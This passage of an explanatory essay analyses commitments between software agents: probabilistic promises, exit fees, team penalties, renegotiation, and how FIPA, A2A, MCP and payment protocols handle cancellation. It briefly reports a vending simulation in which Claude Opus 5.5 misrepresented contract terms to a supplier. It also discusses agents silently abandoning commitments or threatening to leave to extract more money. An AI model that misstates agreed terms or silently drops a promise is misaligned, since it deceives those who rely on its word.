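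| None (it closes the door only when this pays, with probability 1/3) | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| With probability at least 0.6 | 9.06 | 6.84 | 15.90 |
| With probability at least 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| With certainty | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

These agents cooperate to maximize their joint reward, which is highest when the promised probability is 0.7, but the creditor does best when the promise is certain. A clinic that gets no share of the courier's earnings would therefore want a higher probability than the one that maximizes their combined reward.

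The agent can always reach the door, so the probability is 0.7 rather than 1 only because the agent may decide not to go. Durfee and Singh give a similar example in which a robot can reliably open a gate for a user, who gains 3 if it does. Half the time, the robot learns on the way that opening the gate would leave it with −5.01, while going somewhere safe would leave it with −0.81. Opening the gate would then leave the robot 4.2 worse off, which is more than the user gains. The best promise for the two together is therefore to open the gate with probability 0.5.

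A probability alone does not show this difference. A clinic that hears "0.8" cannot tell whether the other 20% is due to traffic or to days when the courier expects to prefer other work. The clinic might respond to traffic by asking the courier to leave earlier, and to competing work by offering more money. The debtor should therefore state how much of the risk comes from its own choices.

Somebody also has to choose p. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) presents a method for choosing commitments between cooperating agents. The method found nearly optimal commitments in a fraction of the time that less specialized methods needed.

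### Averages and worst cases

The 2020 version of the constraint averages over everything the debtor is unsure about. Suppose a route always succeeds if a bridge is open but succeeds with probability 0.6 if it is closed, and the courier considers both equally likely. The average is 0.8, so the courier may promise a 0.8 probability of success. But when the bridge is closed, the clinic's chance is only 0.6. If the courier has misjudged how often the bridge is closed, the average is wrong too.

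*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) uses a stricter version, where the promised probability must hold in every environment the debtor considers possible. The courier could then promise a probability of at most 0.6 on this route. This protects the clinic from a mistaken estimate of how often the bridge is closed, but not from a possibility the courier never considered.

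Without an estimate of how likely each environment is, the agent can't maximize its average reward. It instead minimizes its maximum regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy that keeps the promise would have earned if the agent had known its environment. In one test, an agent moved between two places with uncertain rewards and had to finish where it started. After 13 steps, its maximum regret was 21 when it always chose the action with the smallest immediate regret, and 5 when it looked one step ahead and replanned.

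Looking further ahead did not always reduce regret. In a maze with an unknown number of slippery cells, where the agent had promised to reach its destination with probability 0.6, a moderate lookahead led to less regret than a long one. One reason is that this version of the program allowed only fixed choices, not random ones.

When an agent learns that its actions work differently than expected, good faith may also require it to change its policy. Durfee and Singh called this an open problem in 2015. Suppose the courier discovers that route A is blocked and a third route, absent from its original policy, is clear. Under the replanning rule in the 2020 paper, the courier only has to match what its old policy would now achieve, which may be nothing, so it may take the clear route but does not have to. If a clinic is waiting for its kits, the courier should be obliged to take the clear route.

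### When the odds fall

The clinic can end up with worse odds than it was promised even if the courier follows an allowed policy. If the shop has a parcel on 40% of days and the courier plans for this, the clinic's chance is 0.82 overall but only 0.7 on days when the courier takes route B. On those days, the courier knows after noon that the chance is only 0.7, but the clinic does not.

The difference can affect what the clinic should do. Suppose a missed delivery would cost the clinic $100 and a backup courier costs $25. With a 0.8 chance of delivery, the expected loss is $20, so the clinic should not hire the backup. At 0.7, the expected loss is $30, so it should. If the courier honors the constraint but sends no message, the clinic cannot make that choice.

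The gap can be larger when an agent reaches a state from which its original policy had no chance of success, as in an example from the 2020 paper. Its required probability of success is then zero, so it may pursue its own rewards without restriction. A courier in that position could spend the afternoon on other work and still have kept its promise in the probabilistic sense, while the clinic still expected an 80% chance of success.

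The constraint therefore cannot replace the duty to notify. In the 2016 tests, the agents had a reason not to communicate, because an enemy might detect their messages. The courier has no such reason, so a designer could require it to tell the clinic whenever the chance of delivery falls below the promised p, whether the cause is traffic or its own decision.

### Can the creditor check the promise?

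If the kits don't arrive, the courier may have followed an allowed policy and been unlucky. If they do arrive, it may have taken route B in breach of its promise and been lucky. Suppose the clinic initially thinks it equally likely that the courier delivers with probability 0.8, as promised, or always takes route B. A missed delivery raises the probability that it always takes route B from 50% to only 60%:

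0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6

An on-time delivery lowers it to about 47%. The clinic would need about 110 comparable deliveries to tell the two couriers apart with a 5% risk of a false accusation and an 80% chance of detecting the breach.

Silent abandonment leaves stronger evidence, because a courier that gives up never delivers. But one missed delivery doesn't prove that the courier gave up. If one courier in twenty gives up and the others deliver with probability 0.8, a missed delivery is nearly four times as likely to result from bad luck as from giving up.

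The clinic could learn more by checking what the courier did. A hospital investigating a failed treatment can read the patient's records to see whether the physician followed accepted practice. Similarly, the courier could give its policy to a third party when it makes the promise and later release a log of its route and what it knew at each point. Somebody would also have to check the 0.9 and 0.7 figures against past trips, and any random choices would need a record that the courier could not alter. Munindar Singh's approach requires much less because it relies only on observable events.

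The separate promise to report by 12:30, suggested earlier, is easier to check. The courier controls whether it sends a message but not the traffic, so it can promise delivery with probability 0.8 and promise the report without a probability.

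## When may an agent pay to leave or ask for new terms?

When the clinic and the courier make their deal, they could list the events that would excuse each side from it, such as a closed bridge or an emergency call to carry blood. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) calls this a contingency contract and gives three reasons why it suits software agents badly. Nobody can foresee every event that matters. The list grows very quickly, because combinations of events matter too. And if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about it. For example, the clinic cannot check whether the emergency call was real.

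Their alternative is a leveled commitment contract, which sets a fee for each party in advance. Either party can leave at any time and for any reason by paying its fee to the other. With a fee of zero nobody is bound, and with a high enough fee nobody ever leaves, so the fee determines how firm the commitment is. In the notation used earlier, the courier's right to leave is a promise by the clinic:

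C(clinic, courier, the courier gives notice and pays $20, the clinic releases the courier)

A courier that pays therefore ends its commitment by release and violates nothing.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

Suppose the clinic pays $60 for the delivery, either side can leave for a $20 fee, and another job that costs the courier the same to carry out pays o dollars. If the courier ignores what the clinic might do, it leaves when o − 20 > 60, that is, when o > 80.

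But the clinic may want to leave as well, if it finds a cheaper courier. In that case the first courier is free to take the other job and receives $20 instead of paying it. Suppose the courier has to announce its decision first, and that if it stays, the clinic will leave with probability r. The courier then compares two amounts:

leave: o − 20

stay: r(o + 20) + (1 − r) × 60

Leaving is better only if:

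o > 60 + 20(1 + r)/(1 − r)

With r = 0.2, the other job has to pay more than $90.

Sandholm and Lesser find r by reasoning backwards from the last decision. If the courier has already left, the clinic is free and has no reason to pay. If the courier has stayed, the clinic leaves when another courier charges less than $60 − $20 = $40. Suppose the clinic's cheapest quote is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $120. The chance that it is below $40 is then 20/100, so r = 0.2.

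This waiting can keep a wasteful contract in force. Suppose the other job pays $88 and the clinic's best quote is $45. Both would be better off if the courier left and paid the $20 fee. The courier would have $68 instead of $60, and the clinic would pay $45 − $20 = $25 instead of $60. But neither leaves, because $88 is below the courier's threshold and $45 is above the clinic's, so the courier delivers the kits.

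Both sides may wait if they must announce their decisions at the same time. Suppose the other job is equally likely to pay anything from nothing to $100. The courier then leaves only if the job pays more than about $84, and the clinic leaves only if the quote is below about $36. If the job pays $82 and the quote is $38, neither leaves, even though each would gain $2 by paying its fee and leaving.

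If the agents simply exchanged messages, each would try to answer last, because an agent that knows the other has left can claim it meant to stay. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each agent send its decision in encrypted form and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. Mistaken beliefs are harder to fix. A courier that wrongly thought r was 0.5 would hold out for $120, which no job in this example pays. The clinic would lose too, because it gains on average when the courier leaves.

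### When exit fees beat a binding contract

Even with this waiting, both parties can expect to do better than under a binding contract. The table's figures are averages and use the same ranges of job offers and quotes.

| Contract | Courier receives | Clinic pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $70.00 |
| Binding, at $60 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| At $60, either side may leave for $20, and the courier decides first | $62.40 | $57.20 |
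| At $59, only the courier may leave, for $11 | $63.50 | $59.00 |

The last row uses the method from Sandholm and Lesser's proof of their general result. They set one party's fee so high that this party never leaves, then set the other party's fee so that its departure costs the first party nothing on average. Here a replacement costs the clinic $70 on average, and the courier's $11 fee reduces that to $59, the contract price. The courier leaves when the other job pays more than $59 + $11 = $70, which is also what the clinic expects to pay for a replacement.

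For any binding contract, they prove that some leveled contract gives both parties a higher expected payoff if at least one of these conditions holds:

- There is some chance that the courier will be offered more than the clinic expects to pay elsewhere, and a limit to how cheap the clinic's other quotes can be.
- There is some chance that the clinic will be quoted less than the courier expects to earn elsewhere, and a limit to how well the courier's other jobs can pay.

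An exit fee can also make a deal possible where no binding price would work. In one example, a customer expects to find the service elsewhere for 50 and a supplier expects to earn 55 elsewhere, so no binding price suits both. If they agree on a price of 52.5, and the customer can leave for a fee of 30 and the supplier for a fee of 20, the customer expects to pay about 46 and the supplier expects to receive about 62.

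These proofs assume that both agents know the odds of each other's offers, that the offers are independent and that neither agent minds risk. They also depend on the party left behind still having a workable alternative. Sandholm and Lesser analyze a case where one party must let an outside offer expire before it learns whether the other will leave. If its remaining options are poor enough, an exit fee does not help. The clinic is in this position after 13:00, when a replacement can no longer arrive in time.

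A fee that rises during the day would reflect this, and would charge the courier more for holding back a decision to leave. Sandholm and Lesser also recommend rising fees, but to stop agents from endlessly leaving and rejoining deals.

Their model leaves out agents that neither deliver nor pay, but a real courier can fail to appear. Suppose the penalty for failing without notice is F and the clinic collects it half the time. Silence then costs the courier F/2 on average, so paying the $20 fee is cheaper only if F is above $40. An exit fee discourages silent abandonment only if it is lower than the expected penalty for silence. The clinic could make the penalty easier to collect by requiring a deposit.

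### Agents tempted away from a team

The right penalty may depend on the situation. In *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents*, Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings (2001) designed agents that decide when to cooperate and when to drop a contract for something better. They hypothesized that agents coordinate more effectively if they can adjust both how firmly they commit and the penalty for leaving. They tested this in a simulated grid world with three levels of commitment (total, partial and loose) and three kinds of penalty (fixed, partial and based on sunk cost).

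Agents that work together for a long time can also be penalized through their record. Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000) studied this in *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* using SPIRE, a simulation in which a team repeats the same set of tasks every week and some members receive outside offers that conflict with their tasks. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) then compared two penalty policies in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*. Their teams had 60 agents and worked for 52 simulated weeks. Each week had 2,000 tasks worth between 5 and 100, and 600 outside offers worth between 100 and 195.

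An agent that accepts an offer defaults on its task, and SPIRE gives the task to a free teammate if there is one. Each default costs the team, and costs more if no teammate is free. All members share the cost equally.

Under the ranking policy, agents with better records receive more valuable tasks. At the end of each week, SPIRE halves an agent's score, then subtracts 1 for each default that a teammate could cover and 5 for each default that nobody could cover. If an agent starts at zero and in one week has two defaults that a teammate could cover and one that nobody could, its score drops to −7, then rises to −3.5 after a week without defaults.

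The discount policy assigns tasks at random but reduces an agent's pay for ten of them each week based on its score, where a higher score means a worse record. An agent with a score of 2 keeps about 92% of the pay for those ten tasks, one with a score of 5 keeps 52%, and one with a score of 8 keeps 12%. A second reduction, usually smaller, is then applied based on the team's overall record.

The agents weighed each offer against the future income they expected to lose. Some also valued "brownie points", a private measure of how responsibly they had behaved, so they might refuse a profitable offer for the team's sake.

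In teams of identical agents, members earned the most when they sometimes defaulted. Those that defaulted too readily lost more through team costs than they gained from offers, and those that rarely defaulted missed good opportunities. Giving brownie points a small weight raised incomes under the ranking policy but not under the discount policy.

The discount policy produced fewer defaults and more income from the team's own tasks, though individuals tended to earn somewhat less overall, partly because SPIRE discarded the deducted pay. Grosz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to predictability. An agent can calculate quite accurately how much a default will reduce its pay, but its rank depends on what the other agents do. When they raised the number of outside offers from 10% to 75% of the number of tasks, the share of offers for which no teammate was free rose from almost zero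 to 48% under the ranking policy, but only to 6% under the discount policy.

In mixed teams, less responsible agents earned slightly more than their teammates, who helped pay for their defaults. But teams of only less responsible agents earned less than teams of responsible ones. Rankings can also stop deterring defaults. In the earlier experiments by Sullivan and colleagues, the less responsible agents always ranked lowest, so they had little left to lose, and they defaulted more often as the number of responsible teammates grew.

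Penalties can also make agents reluctant to commit. Grosz and colleagues describe a study by Teague and Sonenberg in which agents chose among tasks in two rounds. Exit penalties generally lowered the group's results, because agents that expected better offers in the second round avoided joint tasks in the first.

SPIRE shows how penalties affect the temptation to default. It can't show whether they affect honesty, because the simulation registers every default immediately and looks for a replacement, so no agent could leave without the team finding out.

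### A procedure for asking for new terms

The courier may prefer to change the deal instead of leaving it, for example by delivering at 18:00 for $50. Since a renegotiation consists of a release and a new commitment, the main danger is that one takes effect without the other. A safe procedure could work like this:

1. Either party sends a proposal. It identifies the commitment and the version it would replace, gives the new terms in full and says when the proposal expires.
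2. Version 1 stays in force, so the courier keeps preparing to deliver by 15:00.
3. The other party accepts, refuses or makes a counterproposal. If it doesn't answer before the proposal expires, that counts as a refusal.
4. Once both have agreed, the clinic sends a single message that releases the courier from version 1 and confirms version 2.
5. If they don't agree, version 1 still applies. The courier can deliver, pay to leave or cancel openly.

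The second step prevents an agent from treating a request as permission. The courier's stored record should mark new terms as "proposed" until the clinic confirms them, so that a later summary doesn't present them as agreed.

Version numbers prevent conflicting agreements when proposals cross. Suppose the courier proposes 18:00 for $50 just as the clinic proposes 16:00 for $60, and each accepts the other's proposal. Without a rule, the clinic expects the kits at 18:00 while the courier plans for 16:00. Under the procedure above, the clinic accepts by sending its confirmation, which replaces version 1 with delivery at 18:00. The courier's acceptance of 16:00 then arrives, but it has no effect because it refers to version 1. The courier follows version 1 until it receives the confirmation, and the clinic should not rely on the new time until the courier acknowledges the confirmation.

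The clinic sends the deciding message because it is the creditor and the change includes a release. The courier is protected because the clinic can confirm only terms that the courier has proposed or accepted. If both keep a copy of each version, either can check later claims about what they agreed to. A supplier could have used such a copy to check the terms in the vending simulation where Claude Opus 5.5 misrepresented them.

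The compulsory notice rule for planners is still needed because agents may not renegotiate even when they can. In Yao and colleagues' resource games, agents could have renegotiated before they bought anything, but they sometimes abandoned their agreements without notice instead.

### When a request is a threat

A debtor can get more money by threatening to leave. Suppose that at 13:30 the courier asks for $80 instead of $60 and hints that it will otherwise go elsewhere. It is too late to find a replacement, and missing the kits would cost the clinic $100. If the courier paid its $20 fee and left, the clinic would lose $80 overall, so paying $80 for the delivery would be no worse. The courier may be bluffing, since it would gain by leaving only if another job paid more than $80, but the clinic can't see its other offers.

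A larger fee removes the courier's leverage. To make the clinic no worse off if it refuses, the fee should be:

fee = clinic's cost if the courier leaves − contract price

After 13:00, the fee is $40, which is the clinic's $100 loss from a missed delivery minus the $60 agreed price. Before 13:00, a $10 fee is enough because the clinic can still hire a replacement for $70 on average. With the $40 fee, the clinic loses $60 whether the courier delivers at the agreed price or leaves after the clinic refuses to pay more. The clinic therefore has no reason to pay extra, and the courier gains by leaving only if another job pays more than $100.

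Some late requests are reasonable. If a bridge closes and the detour costs the courier another $30, the clinic may be glad to share the expense. The clinic usually can't verify such a claim at the time, but it can record requests and notice if a courier's problems always arise after 13:00.

### Does a fee turn a promise into a price?

A clinic whose courier may leave for $10 has been promised either test kits, or $10 and a warning. Someone who thinks, as Scanlon does, that the purpose of a promise is to give assurance could object that the courier has promised very little.

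Contract lawyers have a similar theory, "efficient breach", under which a party should be free to break a contract if it gains more than the other party loses and pays full compensation. Suppose the courier is offered an $85 job before 13:00. Taking it earns the courier $25 more, while the clinic pays $10 more for a replacement. If the courier pays a $10 fee, it comes out $15 ahead and the clinic loses nothing on average.

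Critics reply that compensation is often incomplete, because courts overlook some losses and suing is expensive. They also object that a promise to deliver is different from a promise to either deliver or pay. The courier could have asked the clinic for a release instead, and the clinic might have bargained for part of the $15.

Exit fees avoid some of these problems. Sandholm and Lesser point out that the law has usually assessed a penalty after a breach, whereas their contracts fix the amount beforehand. The clinic knows how easily the courier can leave, and it can insist on a higher fee or arrange a backup. It has also agreed to these terms, so a courier that pays and leaves has not deceived it.

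If a courier abandons a delivery to a clinic, an exit fee can compensate the clinic only for losses that money can cover. It doesn't help a patient who needed a test that afternoon and was never a party to the contract. The contract for such a delivery should have no exit fee, and a courier that wants to leave should have to ask the clinic for a release.

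## What do deployed protocols do about unfinished promises?

The courier can ask for a release, or pay its fee and leave, only by sending a message that the clinic's software understands. When different companies build the two agents, these messages come from a protocol, which is a published set of message types with rules for when to send them. The clinic needs to know whether the protocol records each side's obligations, which side may end the arrangement, whether that side must tell the other, and whether the two can change the terms.

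The word "cancel" is confusing here because most protocols use it for a message from the party that asked for the work. In the life cycle, that message is a release, since the creditor releases a commitment and the debtor cancels it.

### FIPA's requests and contracts

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, wrote the best-known early standards for messages between agents. In FIPA's (2002) request protocol, one agent, the initiator, asks another, the participant, to do something. The participant refuses or agrees, though it may skip the "agree" message if the job is very quick. Once it has agreed, it must eventually report that it has finished or failed.

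The request-when variant fits the courier's promise. The clinic asks the courier to deliver once the clinic has confirmed. The courier agrees, which creates a conditional commitment, and waits. The clinic's confirmation detaches the commitment, making it unconditional. If the courier later cannot deliver, it sends a failure message.

In another FIPA protocol, the Contract Net, agents compete for a task. Suppose the clinic asks five couriers for proposals by 9:00. Three propose a price and a delivery time, one refuses and one doesn't answer. The clinic accepts one proposal and rejects the other two. Proposals are binding, so the chosen courier is committed as soon as the clinic accepts.

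FIPA included the 9:00 deadline because a courier that never answered could otherwise keep the clinic waiting indefinitely. The same thing can happen after acceptance, when more is at stake. The clinic may state when it would like the next message, but the protocol doesn't require a deadline for the work. If the courier sends neither "done" nor "failure", the conversation stays open.

Only the initiator, here the clinic, can cancel. The participant, here the courier, then reports that the interaction is over or that the cancellation failed. Neither side has a message for changing the terms once the clinic has accepted a proposal. Either side can reply that it did not understand a message, which may end the interaction and make any commitments in it "null and void". A garbled message could therefore free the courier without the clinic intending to release it.

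### Messages about private intentions

FIPA's formal definitions are weaker than these rules suggest. In a separate library of message types, FIPA (2002) defines "agree" as a statement about what the sender intends. For the courier, this amounts to:

agree(courier, clinic, deliver, confirmed) = inform(clinic, "the courier intends to deliver once the clinic has confirmed")

If the courier had that intention when it sent the message, the message was true, even if the courier changed its mind at noon. The definition doesn't specify what the courier must do after that.

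"Cancel" has a similar definition. The clinic uses it to tell the courier that it no longer intends the courier to deliver, but this doesn't instruct the courier to stop. To stop the delivery, the clinic has to send a separate request, which the courier may also ignore.

The failure message doesn't fit the courier at noon either, because it means that the sender attempted a feasible action, did not complete it and no longer intends to. A courier that takes the better-paid job before setting out hasn't attempted the delivery. It could use a more basic message, "disconfirm", to tell the clinic, which still expects the delivery, that it won't happen. But neither the request protocol nor the Contract Net includes a step for that message.

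Munindar Singh's objection to private mental states applies to these definitions, because the clinic cannot tell an honest "agree" from a dishonest one. FIPA assumes that senders are sincere, and its standard does not cover cases where an agent might prefer not to be.

Singh would instead define messages by the commitments they create. An "agree" message would create a practical commitment, a promise to bring something about. A "done" message would create a dialectical commitment, a claim that something is true. If the clinic's shelf is empty when the courier reports that the kits have arrived, the claim is false, whatever the courier believed.

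There is some evidence that companies used FIPA's standards, but little that they relied on these promises. FIPA had 56 member organizations in June 2002, but membership shows interest rather than use. Telecom Italia developed JADE, a widely used software platform that follows the standards. In 2008 its engineers described two working applications built on an extension of JADE, one of which guided technicians through repairs, but building on JADE doesn't show that the agents made each other promises. VIPS's *FIPA ACL*, a brief reference page, lists FIPA's message language as deprecated and reports that mainstream language-model agents do not use it.

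### Undoing work and releasing a debtor

Business software handles unfinished work with sagas, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for jobs too long to run as a single database transaction. A saga divides the job into steps that take effect one at a time, and the designer gives each step a compensating step that reverses it as far as possible. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

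Suppose the clinic's software pays a courier, books a nurse and sends out appointment times, then finds that no treatment room is free. The saga cancels the appointments and the nurse's booking, then requests a refund from the courier.

WS-BusinessActivity, a web-service standard from the 2000s, applies this idea across companies. A coordinator keeps track of the participants. It can tell a participant to cancel while the work is unfinished. After a participant reports that it has completed its work, the coordinator tells it either to close, which makes the result final, or to compensate. Until then, a participant that has finished still owes something:

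C(participant, coordinator, coordinator sends "compensate", the participant undoes its work)

The participant can also send messages of its own, either to exit or to report that it cannot complete the work. These are closer to what the courier needs at noon than anything in FIPA's request protocol, although neither proposes new terms.

A release removes work that the debtor has yet to do, while compensation gives new work to a party that has already done its part. If the courier quits at noon without having started, it has nothing to undo, so the software can record that every company is back where it began, even though the clinic has turned other couriers away and still has no kits.

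Business-document standards also separate cancelling from deleting. With the Open Applications Group's *Cancel*, a sender that does not own a record asks its owner to cancel it. If a buyer cancels a purchase order, the supplier has to work out consequences that deleting the record would not cover, such as what to do with goods it has already made.

WS-Agreement came the closest of these older standards to a written commitment. The Open Grid Forum published it in 2007 for contracts about computing services. Each guarantee names the party that owes it and can state a penalty. Its status is fulfilled, violated or not yet determined. A companion standard added renegotiation in 2011.

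### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Google introduced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and more than 150 organizations support the protocol, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them use it for important work.

The agent that asks is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server. In the courier's case, the clinic's agent is the client and the courier is the server. A2A treats the server as opaque, so the client sees none of its plans, memory or tools. It sees a task, which has an identifier and one of nine states:

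- Submitted or working: the work is waiting or under way.
- Input required or authorization required: the server needs something before it can continue.
- Completed, failed, canceled or rejected: the task has ended and cannot restart.
- Unspecified: the state is unknown.

A task records only part of a promise. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists its contents as identifiers, a status, outputs, past messages and free-form extra data. It has no field for an antecedent or a deadline, so "40 test kits by 15:00" would appear only in the text of a message, where software can't easily check it. A2A also doesn't state exactly when the server becomes committed. The nearest equivalent is the creation of the task, because the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* says an agent may first exchange messages about the scope of the work "before committing to a Task object".

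The cancel request is a release because the client sends it. The server tries to stop the task but may not succeed. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the example of a task that has already finished. The server must check that the client has permission to access the task. This protects the clinic from strangers, but it may not settle the question of standing that Wei and colleagues raised. If Alice and Bob reach the courier through the same office assistant, they appear to the server as one client, so it cannot distinguish whether Alice or Bob is cancelling Alice's order.

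A2A does let a debtor announce that it is withdrawing. A server can mark a task as rejected at the start, or later, once it has decided that it "can't or won't proceed". The status can include a message, so the courier could write at noon that it has taken another job. A2A is better here than FIPA, whose failure message is meant for tasks the agent has attempted.

But the same state applies whether a courier turns down an order at 8:00 or drops a confirmed order at noon. Only the second is a violation, and the clinic has to check the task's history to tell which happened. Some software also fails to separate decisions from accidents. Corti, a health-care AI company, reports rejected tasks as failed on one of its two interfaces, with an explanation in the message.

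Rejection also ends the task, so the agents would need a new one to agree on different terms, which A2A can link to the old one. A better method is for the courier to set the task to "input required" and ask whether 18:00 would work. The task then stays open while the clinic decides, much as the old terms stay in force under the renegotiation procedure described earlier. A2A doesn't define what a proposal contains or what counts as accepting it, so both agents have to interpret ordinary text.

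The most important gap is that the courier may never update the task. If it gives up at noon, the state can remain "working" for days. A server can send the clinic status changes over an open connection or to an address the clinic has registered, but it doesn't have to support either method. The clinic can always ask for the current state, but a courier that has forgotten the delivery may still report "working", and the clinic can't check this because the courier's plans are hidden.

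Version 1.0 does make neglected tasks easier to find. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, a client that lost a task's identifier previously had no way to keep following the work. It can now list its tasks, filtered by state and sorted by last update. The clinic could search this list for tasks that have been "working" since the morning without an update. An old timestamp is a good reason to ask the courier about the task, though it doesn't prove that the courier has given up.

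### Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The agent's software is the client, and the server runs the tool. Suppose the courier company offers its delivery service as an MCP tool, and the clinic's agent calls it.

In the Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, only the client can cancel an ordinary request (*Cancellation*, 2026). A server may send a cancellation message only to close a subscription to updates. The server may ignore the client's cancellation if it can't stop the work, and the client should ignore any result that arrives after it cancels.

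Over a web connection, a client cancels a request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for an answer, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A brief network failure at the clinic would therefore release the courier by accident. This is a poor rule for promises, though it may be sensible for a database search that nobody is waiting for anymore. MCP also recommends a time limit for every request, after which the client should cancel and stop waiting.

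In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), longer jobs can use tasks, which are now an optional extension. When the client calls a tool, the server may return a task identifier instead of a result, and the client then checks the task's status from time to time. MCP first offered tasks as an experiment in November 2025, and the proposal for the present version describes that experiment as a stopgap.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server must not return a task identifier until it has stored the task durably, so the record exists before the client receives any assurance. A similar rule for chatbots would help with the empty commitments that Tang and colleagues found, because a chatbot could not announce that it had set a reminder until the reminder was in the scheduler. Clients should also store task identifiers so that they can resume checking after a crash.

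When a client asks to cancel a task, the server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop working. The client may delete all its information about the task as soon as it sends the request. The clinic could therefore cancel the order, delete all record of it, and still receive 40 kits from the courier. A stricter task protocol, from the defense company Anduril, requires an agent that receives a cancellation to either end the task or return an error explaining why it can't.

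MCP's task states are working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled, with no equivalent of A2A's "rejected". A server may use "failed" only for errors in the protocol's own request system. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a task still counts as completed if the tool itself reports an error. A courier that decides against a delivery would probably return a result marked as an error, with its reason in the text. The clinic's software would then receive the status "completed" and would have to check the result to find out that no kits were coming.

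A task can also have a time to live, which works differently from a deadline. When that time is up (an hour in one of the specification's examples), the server may mark the task as failed and then delete it, so the clinic may have no record on the server to point to later. The server can also change the time to live during the task without asking the client.

### The messages compared

The table matches each protocol's messages to the life cycle. In all four columns, the debtor is the agent doing the work.

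| Step | FIPA | WS-BusinessActivity | A2A 1.0 | MCP tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debtor commits | "Agree", or a proposal that the initiator accepts | Joins the transaction | Creates a task, roughly | Returns a task identifier, roughly |
| The debtor discharges the commitment | "Done", with or without a result | "Completed", but it may still have to compensate | Completed | Completed, with no error in the result |
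| The creditor releases the debtor | "Cancel" | "Cancel" | Cancel request | Cancel request |
| The debtor withdraws | No message in the protocol unless it has become unable to act | "Exit" or "cannot complete" | Rejected, with an optional reason | No separate state; an error in a "completed" result |
| The debtor proposes new terms | No message after acceptance | No message | A question under "input required" | A question under "input required" |
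| The deadline for the work passes | No message | No message | No change of state | No change of state, but the server may delete the task after its time to live |

None of these protocols has a single message for withdrawing from a commitment, explaining why, and proposing new terms. A2A comes closest, but the courier must either end the task with an explanation or keep it open and ask the clinic about new terms. It can do both in sequence, and keep the clinic informed, by asking first and rejecting the task only after the clinic has refused.

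The last row matters most for silent abandonment. In A2A and MCP, unlike in the life cycle, a missed deadline does not normally change the state. Only the server changes it, and the server may have dropped the commitment. The clinic therefore needs its own copy of the deadline and its own timer.

A designer can add some of what is missing without replacing A2A. A server can declare extensions to the protocol and require clients to support them. An extension could attach a deadline, an antecedent and a version number to each task, and require the server to reject the task before taking conflicting work. The client would still have to trust the server to follow that last rule.

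### Agents that spend money

Payment protocols record promises more exactly, because a disputed purchase costs somebody money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, records what a shopper has authorized in digitally signed statements called mandates. If the shopper will be present for the purchase, they approve the exact goods and price in a cart mandate. Otherwise, they sign an intent mandate in advance, which might allow an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $200 before Friday.

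The merchant signs the cart too, and so guarantees the order. In the four-part notation, its promise is:

C(merchant, shopper, the shopper pays before the cart expires, the listed goods at the listed price)

If the shopper doesn't pay in time, this commitment expires and the merchant owes nothing. The intent mandate, by contrast, gives the agent permission to buy the tickets but doesn't record a promise to buy them. If the agent told the shopper it would get the tickets and then forgot, the permission would run out on Friday and the merchant would have no reason to notice. Merchants and banks have signed evidence of the agent's permission, but the shopper has nothing comparable to show what it promised.

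Revoking a mandate ends the agent's permission to make further payments, but it is not a release either, because the merchant and the shopper may still owe each other something for an order the agent has already placed.

OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. A shopper's agent opens a checkout with a merchant, changes it, and then completes or cancels it. The payment credential has a maximum amount and an expiry time. After the purchase, the merchant can send order updates, including notice that it has shipped, cancelled or refunded the order. Google and several retailers followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which also covers order updates and refunds.

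These updates give a merchant a standard way to report that it won't deliver, which is an open withdrawal by the debtor. But reporting a new delivery date is not a renegotiation, because the shopper has not accepted the new date. A refund compensates for a payment the shopper has already made, but as in Singh's merchant example, it does not mean that the shopper released the merchant.

### Why commitment protocols did not catch on

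Researchers had long designed protocols around explicit commitments, such as those in *Commitment Machines*. Yet in 2012, after more than a decade of research, Chesani, Mello and colleagues wrote in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* that the adoption of commitments was "yet to come", and they could not point to concrete applications.

Researchers had modeled realistic cases, including an Irish insurer's handling of car claims and, later, the breast cancer example in *GoCo*. But a model of how an insurer or hospital works is not a system it uses every day.

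Chesani and colleagues gave three reasons. Most commitment languages treated a promise as a statement that was true or false and could not include data such as prices. They also handled time poorly, especially deadlines that become known only once a contract is running. And designers lacked reliable tools to monitor commitments as events occurred.

Their example is a car rental contract. If the car breaks down, the customer gets $200 as soon as they report it, and the agency must normally replace the car within two days. The agency owes another $20 for each day it is late. Suppose the customer reports a breakdown on 3 June and the new car arrives on 8 June. The deadline was 5 June, so the agency owes:

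$200 + 3 × $20 = $260

Nobody could have written that amount into the contract when the customer signed it. The contract also lets anyone pay the rental fee on the customer's behalf, whereas most commitment languages were designed for a debtor who acts or names a substitute. Chesani and colleagues extended the notation to cover such terms and released a free monitoring program that tracks them.

Later work removed more of the first two obstacles. For example, the merchant example in Singh's 2019 course slides includes both prices and relative deadlines. But the main agent protocols still don't include commitments. Neither A2A's task definition nor MCP's has a debtor, creditor or antecedent.

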